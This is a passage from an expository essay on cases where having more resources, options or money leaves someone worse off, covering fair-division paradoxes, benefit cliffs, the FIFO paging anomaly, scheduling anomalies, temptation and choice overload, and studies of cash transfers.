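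Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, proves that no method can satisfy both population monotonicity and the quota rule when there are four states. Others had already proved this for five states, while Webster's method satisfies both for three. Varshney's proof compares parliaments of different sizes, and the problem is still open for four states when the size is fixed. Varshney suggests that a designer can accept some quota violations, accept some paradoxes, settle for an approximate guarantee, or use a lottery that is fair on average.

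### Two users and one computer

With seats, the paradox comes from rounding, but it can also occur when everything is divisible. Suppose Alice and Bob share a computer with 12 units each of memory and processor. Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 unit of memory and 2 of processor, and each of Bob's needs 2 of memory and 1 of processor. Both want to run as many of their own tasks as possible. If they run 4 tasks each, they use all the memory and processor.

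Now somebody adds 12 units of processor.

| Rule | Tasks before (Alice, Bob) | Tasks after (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total number of tasks | 4, 4 | 12, 0 |
| Largest product of the two numbers | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Equal numbers of tasks | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Memory is now the only scarce resource, and Alice completes twice as many tasks with each unit of it as Bob does. Maximising the total number of tasks therefore gives her all of it. Maximising the product of their task counts leaves Bob some memory, but he still completes one task fewer than before, so he has a reason to unplug the new processors.

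Bob loses under the product rule because prices change. The rule gives the same result as a market in which Alice and Bob have equal budgets, say 12 tokens each. Before the upgrade, memory and processor both cost 1 token a unit, so a task costs either of them 3 tokens. Afterwards there is more processor than they can use, so its price falls to zero, and the price of memory rises to 2 tokens. Bob's tasks need a lot of memory and now cost 4 tokens each, while Alice's cost only 2.

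Dominant resource fairness, a rule that some data-centre schedulers use, also gives 6 and 3. It equalises the users' shares of whichever resource each uses most heavily.

Only the rule of equal numbers is resource monotonic here, but Alice could object that it gives her only 4 tasks. If she and Bob split the upgraded computer equally, she would have 6 units of memory and 12 of processor, enough for 6 tasks.

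The same example shows that no rule can satisfy everyone. Suppose a rule always leaves each user at least as well off as they would be with half of the computer.

1. With 12 units of memory and 24 of processor, half of the computer is worth 6 tasks to Alice and 3 to Bob. Those 9 tasks use all the memory, so the rule has to choose exactly 6 and 3.
2. With 24 units of memory and 12 of processor, it has to choose 3 and 6 for the same reason.
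3. If the rule is resource monotonic, Bob can't get more than 3 tasks from the original computer, because he gets 3 after the processor upgrade. Alice can't get more than 3 either, because she gets 3 after the memory upgrade.
4. But 3 tasks each is wasteful, since the original computer can run 4 each.

Moulin and Thomson (1988) proved in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* that no division rule can be efficient and resource monotonic while also leaving everyone at least as well off as an equal split would. They also proved that no efficient and resource monotonic rule can ensure that nobody gets more of every good than somebody else.

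Weakening the guarantee does not remove the conflict unless the rule guarantees nothing. Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) reports that the conflict remains even if the rule guarantees each person only what they would get from a fixed percentage of the total, however small, as long as it is above zero.

Many rules never give anyone less when there is more to share. For example, one can choose a measure of each person's welfare and give everyone the largest equal gain that the resources allow. Extra resources may allow a larger equal gain, and the group can always discard them and keep the old one, so nobody loses.

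### Adding goods and removing chores

These impossibility results rely on goods that people need together, such as computer memory and processing power. People are easier to satisfy if their preferences are linear, meaning each unit of a good is worth a fixed number of points to them, whatever else they have. Websites that help families divide an inheritance collect preferences in this form.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the competitive rule is resource monotonic for goods when preferences are linear. The rule picks a competitive equilibrium in which everyone has the same budget of tokens, which again maximises the product of utilities. People with linear preferences buy whatever gives them the most points per token, so goods are substitutes, and an extra unit of one never raises the price of another. Since everyone still has the same number of tokens and no price has gone up, everyone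 can afford at least what they had before.

Equalising welfare can leave someone worse off when there is more to share, if the measure of welfare depends on the total. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example for a rule that equalises each person's points as a share of what the whole collection is worth to them. Alice, Bob and Carol each have a different favourite among three goods, which they value at 3 points, and they value the other two at 1 point each. Each gets their favourite, worth 60% of their total of 5.

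Then a fourth good arrives, worth 4 points to Bob, 4 to Carol and nothing to Alice. If Bob and Carol split it, each has 5 points, but the whole collection is now worth 9 to each of them, so each has only 56% of its value. To make the shares equal, the rule compensates them with about 7% of Alice's good, which reduces her from 3 points to about 2.8.

The competitive rule lets Alice keep her good and splits the new one between Bob and Carol, so it avoids this problem. But it loses this advantage for chores, which people can't discard. Suppose Alice and Bob have an hour of laundry and an hour of gardening to do. An hour of laundry lowers Alice's utility by 1 point and Bob's by 4, and an hour of gardening lowers Alice's by 4 and Bob's by 1.

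If Alice and Bob divide the chores efficiently, at least one of them bears a cost of 1 or less, because each could do the chore they mind less. Suppose it is Alice. A new washing machine then cuts the laundry to a ninth of an hour. Half of the remaining work would cost Bob 13/18 of a point, so a rule that guarantees him his fair share can't give him chores that cost him more. He therefore does at most 13/18 of an hour of gardening, and Alice has to do at least the other 5/18. That costs her at least 10/9, so she is worse off than before the washing machine, when her cost was at most 1.

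A new lawnmower has the same effect on Bob if he is the one whose cost is 1 or less. Bogomolnaia and colleagues extend the argument to any number of people and two or more chores, showing that no efficient rule that always selects a single outcome and guarantees fair shares can be resource monotonic.

### Land, heirlooms and taking turns

Mathematicians use cake-cutting as a model for dividing something whose parts people value differently, such as land. Erel Segal-Halevi and Balázs Sziklai showed that maximising the product of utilities is resource monotonic if each person may receive several separate pieces. If everyone must receive one connected piece, no efficient rule can be resource monotonic and also give each of n people a piece worth at least 1/n of the cake to them.

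Maximising the product of utilities can also leave someone worse off when there is more to share, if the items are indivisible. Suppose Alice values a piano at 7 and a clock at 5, while Bob values them at 5 and 1. The product is largest when Alice gets the clock and Bob gets the piano, which gives each of them a utility of 5. Then they find a set of letters worth 4 to Bob and nothing to Alice. The product is now largest, at 12 × 4 = 48, when Alice gets both the piano and the clock and Bob gets only the letters. Finding the letters lowers Bob's utility from 5 to 4.

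*Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026) gives a more positive result for simpler preferences, where people either want an item or don't. It proves that for two such people, any resource-monotonic rule that meets five other conditions must maximise the product of their utilities. One of the conditions is that nobody gains by lying about what they want.

Picking sequences avoid the problem without restricting preferences to yes or no. The participants take turns choosing their favourite remaining item, in an order fixed in advance. If someone adds an item, the chooser at every turn has all the old options plus exactly one more. Whichever item they take, the next person is in the same position, so each pick is at least as good as before.

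Taking turns picking items can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. Suppose Alice values four items at 6, 5, 4 and 3, and Bob values them at 10, 3, 2 and 1. If Alice picks first and they alternate, she gets the first and third items, worth 10 to her, and Bob gets the second and fourth, worth 4 to him. If she traded the first item for both of his, she would have 12 and he would have 10.

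### Bargaining over a larger set of options

Economists have proposed rules for what a reasonable bargain would be. John Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Either solution can hurt someone when new options become available. In the first case below, which comes from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 paper, Alice and Bob can initially agree on gains of (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), or any mixture of these. Then (100, 70) becomes possible too. In the second case, they can initially both have 100. Then Alice becomes able to have up to 200 if Bob gives up one point for each point she gains above 100.

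| | First case: before → after | Second case: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75, 75 → 100, 70 | 100, 100 → 100, 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 75, 75 → 77, 77 | 100, 100 → 133, 67 |
| Largest equal gains | 75, 75 → 77, 77 | 100, 100 → 100, 100 |

In the first case, Bob loses 5 points under Nash's solution because Alice can now gain a lot if he gives up a little. In the second, he loses 33 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because Alice's best possible outcome has improved, which entitles her to more. Kalai and Smorodinsky designed their solution to be monotonic only when the other side's best possible outcome stays the same.

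*Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* (1999) models two people dividing inputs that each then uses to produce something. Chen and Maskin require the solution to be efficient, to give equal utility to people with identical prospects, and never to make either person worse off when technology improves. Only one solution meets all three requirements, and it always gives both people equal utility, even when their prospects differ.

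Splitting the inputs in half meets the last two requirements but can be inefficient, for instance if a workshop needs more than half of the inputs to run well.

Equalizing gains requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't need one, since they give the same division if Bob's utility is measured in different units. Chen and Maskin suggest setting each person's utility to 1 for the best outcome they can conceive of under any technology. This scale doesn't change when the options improve, whereas the share-of-the-collection measure, under which Alice lost part of her good, changes whenever a new good arrives.

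### When the formula depends on a person's own income

Tax and benefit rules can leave a person with less money overall when their income rises, even if nothing changes for anyone else. A benefit cliff is an income limit above which someone loses a whole benefit. The British government pays Carer's Allowance to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2026–27 the allowance is £86.45 a week, and a carer who earns more than £204 a week after certain deductions gets none of it.

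The table shows what a carer on the legal minimum wage of £12.71 an hour would receive, before tax and without any other benefits.

| Hours of paid work a week | Earnings | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | £203.36 | £86.45 | £289.81 |
| 17 | £216.07 | none | £216.07 |
| 20 | £254.20 | none | £254.20 |
| 23 | £292.33 | none | £292.33 |

Working a seventeenth hour earns the carer £12.71 but loses them £86.45, so they would have to work 23 hours to get back to the income they had at 16.

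A carer who knows that an extra hour would put them over the earnings limit can turn it down, which amounts to discarding the income in advance. A carer who has already earned the money usually can't give it back, and may have to repay the allowance. Free disposal therefore protects carers only if they know the rule and can control their hours.

A government can remove the cliff by withdrawing the benefit gradually. Britain reduces its main working-age benefit by 55p for each extra pound earned. If it reduced the allowance at the same rate on earnings above £204, the carer would gain about £6 from the seventeenth hour. This would cost more because carers earning up to about £361 a week would then receive part of the allowance. Gradual withdrawals of several benefits can also add up to a loss. If one benefit falls by 55p and another by 50p for the same extra pound, the person who earns it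 ends up 5p poorer.

A tax notch is a threshold above which a higher tax rate applies to a person's whole income. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 7.5% at 300,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 300,000 keeps 285,000, and someone who earns slightly more keeps about 277,500. Anyone who earns more than 300,000 but less than about 308,100 would keep more by earning exactly 300,000.

Pakistan's income tax had notches like this, and Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied them using the tax authority's records in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013). Many taxpayers reported incomes just below the thresholds and unusually few just above them, which is strong evidence that people hold down their reported income to avoid a loss. It is hard to tell from tax records whether people worked less or hid some of their income.

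Kleven and Waseem also found that most taxpayers in the income ranges that nobody should choose stayed there. They attribute this to obstacles such as difficulty adjusting their income and not knowing about the threshold. The number of people who gather below a threshold therefore understates how many would like to be there.

British businesses must register for value-added tax once their turnover passes a threshold. Li Liu, Ben Lockwood and colleagues found in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2021) that many firms keep their reported turnover just below it. Yet almost half of the firms below the threshold had registered voluntarily. Registration lets a firm reclaim the tax on its purchases, so the threshold may be no burden for firms that buy a lot and sell mainly to other businesses.

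## When the agent itself makes poor use of the extra

Even when nobody else responds, an agent can end up worse off with more if it uses the extra badly, like the person with peaked utility who kept all 8 units. An observer can rarely be sure that a person has made such a mistake, but can check a computer that follows a fixed rule by counting.

### More memory, more misses

A computer keeps the blocks of data it is using, called pages, in a limited number of fast memory slots. If a program needs a page that isn't there, a miss occurs and the computer has to fetch the page from slower storage. When all the slots are full, the new page replaces an old one. Under the first-in-first-out rule, the computer replaces the page that arrived earliest, no matter how recently the program used it.

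Suppose a program requests pages 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The sequence comes from a 1969 paper by László Bélády and two colleagues, and it is the first example in *FIFO anomaly is unbounded* (Fornai and Iványi, 2010). The table lists the pages in memory after each request, oldest first.

| Request | Three slots | | Four slots | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | miss | 1 | miss |
| 2 | 1 2 | miss | 1 2 | miss |
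| 3 | 1 2 3 | miss | 1 2 3 | miss |
| 4 | 2 3 4 | miss | 1 2 3 4 | miss |
| 1 | 3 4 1 | miss | 1 2 3 4 | hit |
| 2 | 4 1 2 | miss | 1 2 3 4 | hit |
| 5 | 1 2 5 | miss | 2 3 4 5 | miss |
| 1 | 1 2 5 | hit | 3 4 5 1 | miss |
| 2 | 1 2 5 | hit | 4 5 1 2 | miss |
| 3 | 2 5 3 | miss | 5 1 2 3 | miss |
| 4 | 5 3 4 | miss | 1 2 3 4 | miss |
| 5 | 5 3 4 | hit | 2 3 4 5 | miss |

Three slots give 9 misses and four give 10. The fourth slot saves two misses at first, because pages 1 and 2 are still in memory when the program asks for them again. But because they weren't reloaded, they are now the oldest pages, so page 5 pushes out page 1 just before the program needs it. From then on, each page loaded pushes out the one the program needs next. With three slots, the computer has just reloaded pages 1 and 2, so they stay in memory when page 5 arrives.

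The computer could get back to 9 misses by leaving the fourth slot empty. Disposal is free here, but the first-in-first-out rule doesn't include that option.

The problem does not arise under the least-recently-used rule, which replaces the page that the program has gone longest without using. Under this rule, a memory with k slots holds the k most recently used pages. A memory with k + 1 slots holds all of those pages too, so every request that hits in the smaller memory also hits in the larger one. This argument has the same form as the disposal proof, with the contents of memory in place of bundles.

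Computer scientists call rules with this property stack algorithms. *An Associativity Threshold Phenomenon in Set-Associative Caches* (2023) explains that, roughly speaking, they rank pages independently of memory size. First-in-first-out ranks pages by arrival time, which depends on the number of slots.

| Misses on the same requests | Three slots | Four slots |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 9 | 10 |
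| Least recently used | 10 | 8 |
| Best possible, knowing all future requests | 7 | 6 |

With three slots, the least-recently-used rule can do worse than first-in-first-out, so a rule that never does worse with extra memory is not always the better rule for a given amount of memory.

Bélády and his colleagues conjectured that a larger memory could never cause more than twice as many misses as a smaller one. Fornai and Iványi disproved this with a program that cycles through seven pages. With six slots, first-in-first-out always evicts the page that will be requested next, so every request is a miss. With five slots, only one request in three is a miss if the right pages are in memory in the right order. The ratio of misses approaches 3 as the program runs on, and with 21 pages, a memory of 20 slots can have almost ten times as many misses as one of 19. Mathematicians built these request sequences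 to be as bad as possible. Fornai and Iványi also cite a result from the 1969 paper that rules out the anomaly when the larger memory has at least 2m − 1 slots, where m is the size of the smaller one, so doubling the memory never causes more misses.

### A fourth processor that delays the job

Extra processors can slow a computer down in much the same way. Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example from the mathematician Ronald Graham with nine tasks:

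- Task 1 takes 3 units of time, tasks 2, 3 and 4 take 2 each, tasks 5 to 8 take 4 each, and task 9 takes 9.
- Task 9 can't start until task 1 is finished, and tasks 5 to 8 can't start until task 4 is finished.
- Whenever a processor is free, it takes the lowest-numbered task that is ready.

With three processors, tasks 1, 2 and 3 start immediately and task 4 starts at time 2. When task 1 ends at time 3, task 9 is the only one ready, so it starts and runs until 12. The other two processors do tasks 5 to 8 between times 4 and 12, so all the tasks are done at time 12.

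With four processors, task 4 starts immediately and ends at time 2, so tasks 5, 6 and 7 start then. At time 3 the remaining processor takes task 8, because 8 comes before 9. Task 9, the long one, has to wait until time 6 and ends at 15.

Tasks 1 and 9 take 12 units one after the other, so no number of processors could finish sooner. Moving task 9 ahead of task 8 in the list would bring the four-processor total back to 12. Other apparent improvements also delay the finish. If tasks 5 and 6 no longer have to wait for task 4, three processors take 16 units. If every task is one unit shorter, they take 13.

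Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966) gives a limit on the slowdown. If a set of tasks takes time T on m processors and T′ on m′ processors, then T′/T is at most 1 + (m − 1)/m′. The proof counts processor time in the new schedule.

1. A processor is idle only when no task is ready, so every task that hasn't started is waiting for one that is running. Tracing back from the last task to finish gives a chain of tasks, each of which has to wait for the one before, such that one of them is running whenever any processor is idle.
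2. The old schedule also had to run this chain in order, so the chain takes at most T. At most m′ − 1 processors are idle while it runs, so the total idle time is at most (m′ − 1)T.
3. The old schedule did all the work on m processors in time T, so the work takes at most mT.
4. The new schedule's total processor time is m′T′, and it consists of work and idle time. So m′T′ ≤ mT + (m′ − 1)T, and dividing by m′T gives the bound.

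Going from three processors to four can therefore lengthen a job by at most half. In the nine-task example, the job takes a quarter longer. Going from three to thirty can lengthen it by at most 7%, so a big enough upgrade does little harm even in the worst case. Graham constructed examples that come arbitrarily close to the bound, which still holds if somebody also reorders the list, shortens tasks or removes some of the requirements that one task wait for another.

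Graham adds that if the only change is more processors, some ordering of the list always does at least as well as before. According to the Harvey Mudd slides, the priority rule is easy to implement, whereas finding the best schedule generally takes a much longer search. A sensible compromise is to start with the task that heads the longest chain of remaining work. This gives a finishing time of 12 in the nine-task example, but Graham shows that on four processors it can still take up to 1.6 times as long as the best schedule.

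### A cake that nobody eats

People may know exactly what is best for them and still suffer from having something else within reach. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model someone who chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. Each meal x has two numbers. The first, u(x), is its value to the person when it is the only thing available. The second, v(x), measures how tempting it is. The utility of a menu A is

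U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima run over everything on the menu. At lunchtime the person eats whatever has the largest u + v. The most tempting item on the menu sets the last term, so the person pays a cost whenever they eat something less tempting than that.

Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 2 and v = 2.

| Menu | Meal | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
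| Salad and cake | Salad | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Cake only | Cake | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |

Adding the cake lowers the person's utility from 5 to 3, although they eat the salad either way. They lose 2 because resisting the cake takes self-control. If the cake's temptation were 4 instead of 2, u + v would be 6 for the cake and 5 for the salad, so the person would eat the cake and get a utility of 2, the same as if there had been no salad.

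Free disposal doesn't help at lunchtime, because leaving the cake on the plate costs 2. The person has to remove the option in the morning, for example by booking a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. The village that burned its grain also had to act early, but it did so to influence the raiders, and here there is nobody to influence.

An older approach, dating from a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz, treats the morning and lunchtime versions of a person as having different preferences. Removing the cake helps the morning self and may harm the lunchtime self, so it is hard to say whether the person gains. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person has the same preferences all day, and removing the cake clearly makes them better off.

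Their model also gives a way to detect a loss that ordinary choices hide. The person eats salad whether or not cake is on the menu, so an observer who sees only the meal cannot detect the loss. But someone who would pay to have the cake taken off the menu shows that its presence harms them. They may expect to give in, or to resist and dislike the effort.

### Paying to stay sober

*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach 2019) tested whether people would pay to restrict themselves. The study recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who typically drank heavily, and most of whom earned about 300 rupees a day. They were asked to visit an office every evening for three weeks to take a breathalyser test. Some received 90 rupees a visit whether or not they had been drinking. Others received 60 rupees if they had and 120 if they were sober. A third group tried the sobriety scheme for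 three days and then chose between it and a fixed payment.

Choosing the scheme over a fixed 90 rupees proves little, because a man who expected to be sober most days would earn more from the scheme. The choice is more informative when the fixed payment was at least as high whether he arrived drunk or sober. About half the men preferred the sobriety scheme to a fixed 120 rupees, and about a third preferred it to a fixed 150. The men who turned down 150 gave up at least 30 rupees a day, and 90 on days they arrived drunk.

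Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this. The staff checked that the men understood the options, and demand for the scheme rose slightly over the three weeks, though it should have fallen if the men had been disappointed. Men who had been on the scheme from the start were also more likely to want it at the end than those who had received fixed payments. Schilbach can't rule out that some men wanted to please the researchers, but most studies of this kind have the same problem and find much weaker demand.

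The scheme raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. Overall drinking hardly changed, because most of them started later in the day. Schilbach found no clear effect on work or earnings, but the men's savings rose by more than half compared with men who received similar payments without conditions. So the scheme did help with something the men seem to have cared about.

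Schilbach's summary of other studies suggests that the Chennai drivers were unusually willing to pay for restrictions on their own future choices. In an American experiment on tedious tasks, 59% of students accepted such a restriction when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. But in another study, 86% of Kenyan dairy farmers agreed to a price 15% lower in return for less frequent payments, which made it easier to save. The drivers had been drinking for over a decade on average, so they had had plenty of time to learn what they tended to do with cash in the evening.

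### Too many jams

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, only the most tempting item on a menu does harm, so adding a biscuit to a menu that already has a more tempting cake makes the agent no worse off. They mention that larger menus might be worse simply because there is more to deal with, which psychologists call choice overload, but they leave this out of the model.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stand in a Californian supermarket, with 24 jams at some hours and 6 at others. The large display drew 60% of passing shoppers, against 40% for the small one. But about 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Counting everyone who walked past, about 12% bought jam after the small display and under 2% after the large one, so even if the large display attracted more casual browsers,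 that can't be the whole explanation.

Shoppers could presumably ignore 18 of the 24 jams. Suppose the value of each jam to a shopper is independently equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the effort of considering each one takes away 0.5. Someone who considers n jams and picks the best gets 10n/(n + 1) − 0.5n on average, which is 6 for three jams, about 5.6 for six and −2.4 for all 24. A shopper who considers three and stops gets 6 on average, however long the shelf is. The long shelf does harm only if shoppers feel they have to consider every jam, or if the sight of it puts them off starting.

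A small selection may also give shoppers information. If a shop stocks only six jams, they are probably the popular ones, and a shopper who knows nothing about jam can pick any of them with some confidence. If so, shoppers are behaving sensibly, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether choice is unpleasant. The experiment also measured purchases, and a shopper who goes home without jam hasn't necessarily lost anything.

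The result has been hard to reproduce. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues ran close replications of the jam study and found no such effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with about 5,000 participants. The average effect was almost zero, but more choice helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain the variation using 99 comparisons and about 7,200 participants. They found that larger selections do harm when the options are complex or hard to compare, when the task is difficult (for example, under time pressure), when people don't already know what they like, and when they want to decide with little effort. A longer shelf therefore helps a shopper who has come for apricot jam, but a longer list of pension funds may not help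 someone who has never thought about them and has to choose one by Friday.

The most worrying field evidence concerns pensions. Iyengar, Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang studied nearly 800,000 American employees and found that for every ten extra funds a workplace plan offered, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. Employers often add money to what employees save, so those who don't join can miss out on that money. But companies that offer many funds may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

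Choice overload seems to be real in particular situations but not a general fact about people. Even a large drop in sales at one jam stand isn't enough to show that 24 options are usually worse than 6.

### What lottery winners report

Money is the hardest case for the claim that more can be worse, because it needs no storage and commits its owner to nothing. Popular stories about ruined lottery winners suggest that extra money can still make people worse off. A much-cited 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 winners were not significantly happier than 22 other people, but with so few winners it could easily have missed a real difference.

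*Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2020), by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, is far more informative. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared winners with players who had the same chance of winning, so that luck alone determined who got how much. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The gain was small, about 0.04 standard deviations per $100,000, and the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still. Winners mainly became more satisfied with their finances.

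Averages can hide people who use the money badly. Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba studied Florida lottery winners and found that people who won between $50,000 and $150,000 were half as likely as small winners to go bankrupt in the first two years, but correspondingly more likely to do so three to five years after winning. The prizes seem to have postponed bankruptcies without preventing them, even though the typical winner could have paid off all their unsecured debts. That is a missed opportunity, but it doesn't show that the winners would have been better off without the prize, since they presumably enjoyed spending it.

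### A cash payment that made people feel worse

Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, tested much smaller sums on much poorer people. Between July 2020 and May 2021 they randomly assigned 5,243 low-income Americans who had applied to a charity for pandemic relief to receive $2,000, $500 or nothing. Median household income was about $1,000 a month. Participants answered surveys one, six and 15 weeks after the payment.

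The table gives the average difference from the group that received nothing, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean worse outcomes.

| | $500 | $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Psychological wellbeing | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Health | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Thinking and memory (not significant) | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Jaroszewicz and colleagues had asked 477 social scientists and policymakers, and 971 members of the public, to predict the results. Both groups expected benefits on every measure, with average predictions ranging from 0.16 to 0.65 standard deviations.

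The recipients don't seem to have wasted the money. In the bank records that 43% of participants agreed to share, those who got $500 spent an extra $26 a day over the first two weeks, and those who got $2,000 spent an extra $82. Bills, groceries and transport were among the most common uses recipients reported. The harm appeared mostly in how people felt about their lives, and hardly at all in their answers about things they could count, such as income or the number of days on which something happened.

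Dropout could have distorted these results, since 80% of the people who received nothing answered at least one later survey, compared with 90% and 88% in the two groups that received money. If the people who stopped answering in the unpaid group were doing especially badly, the payments' effects were better than the results show. But for the overall effect to be positive, the missing recipients would have to be doing better than the missing non-recipients by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, the opposite of the pattern among those who answered. Response rates were nearly the same in the two paid groups, and their outcomes did not detectably differ even though one group received four times as much money. Jaroszewicz and colleagues call the effects "non-positive", which is about right, because there is strong evidence that the payments failed to help on these measures but weaker evidence that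 they did harm.

Jaroszewicz and colleagues considered seven explanations for the result. They found little evidence that recipients exaggerated their problems to get more money, spent it on harmful things, fell out with friends, or felt poor because a charity had paid them. The explanation that fits best is that the money made people look more closely at what they owed. Participants who received nothing said they needed another $828 on average to get through the next 30 days. The average was $120 higher among those who received $500 and $192 higher among those who received $2,000. Recipients also thought about money more. The researchers warn that they hadn't planned these tests in advance.

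In their own model of this mechanism, a person who receives a windfall goes through their bills, finds more than they expected, and feels worse for a while. But they also pay some of the bills earlier, which saves them trouble later, so they are better off over their lifetime. If that is right, the surveys measured the unpleasant part, and fifteen weeks may have been too short to see the later benefits.

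Whether the recipients were worse off also depends on what counts as welfare. Orkin and Ridley, in *Psychology and Cash Transfers*, describe one economic view, that people gain to the extent that they choose things they couldn't previously afford. The recipients gained by that standard, since bank records show them buying more, but they didn't gain by their own reports of how they felt.

### Larger and longer payments

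A one-off payment during a pandemic is an unusual test, but *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) reports on a trial that paid 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month. Stress and food security improved a lot at first, but the gains didn't last. According to the Inclusive Economy Lab (2025) at the University of Chicago, people in the $50 group didn't know they were the comparison group. The lab also reports high response rates in both groups, so dropout is less of a concern.

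GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and so has a stake in the question, lists possible reasons for weak results in American trials. The payments may be too small for the cost of living, recipients may use them in such different ways that no single measure improves, and some studies may have too few participants. These reasons would explain an effect near zero better than a negative one.

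A German trial found clearer benefits. It paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with 1,580 who received nothing, according to Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working*. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found large improvements in mental health and wellbeing, and recipients also saved more, slept better and saw more of their friends. A 2026 update found that the gains in mental health and wellbeing remained 18 months after the payments stopped. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that money improves wellbeing when it gives people more control over their lives. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the trial had only 107 recipients. A 2024 review of earlier trials, *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries*, found only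 limited evidence for any particular kind of scheme.

The evidence from poorer countries is more consistent. *Cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2020) combined studies from low- and middle-income countries and found that payments raised wellbeing and mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations on average, measured roughly two years later. Payments that were larger relative to the recipient's income had larger effects.
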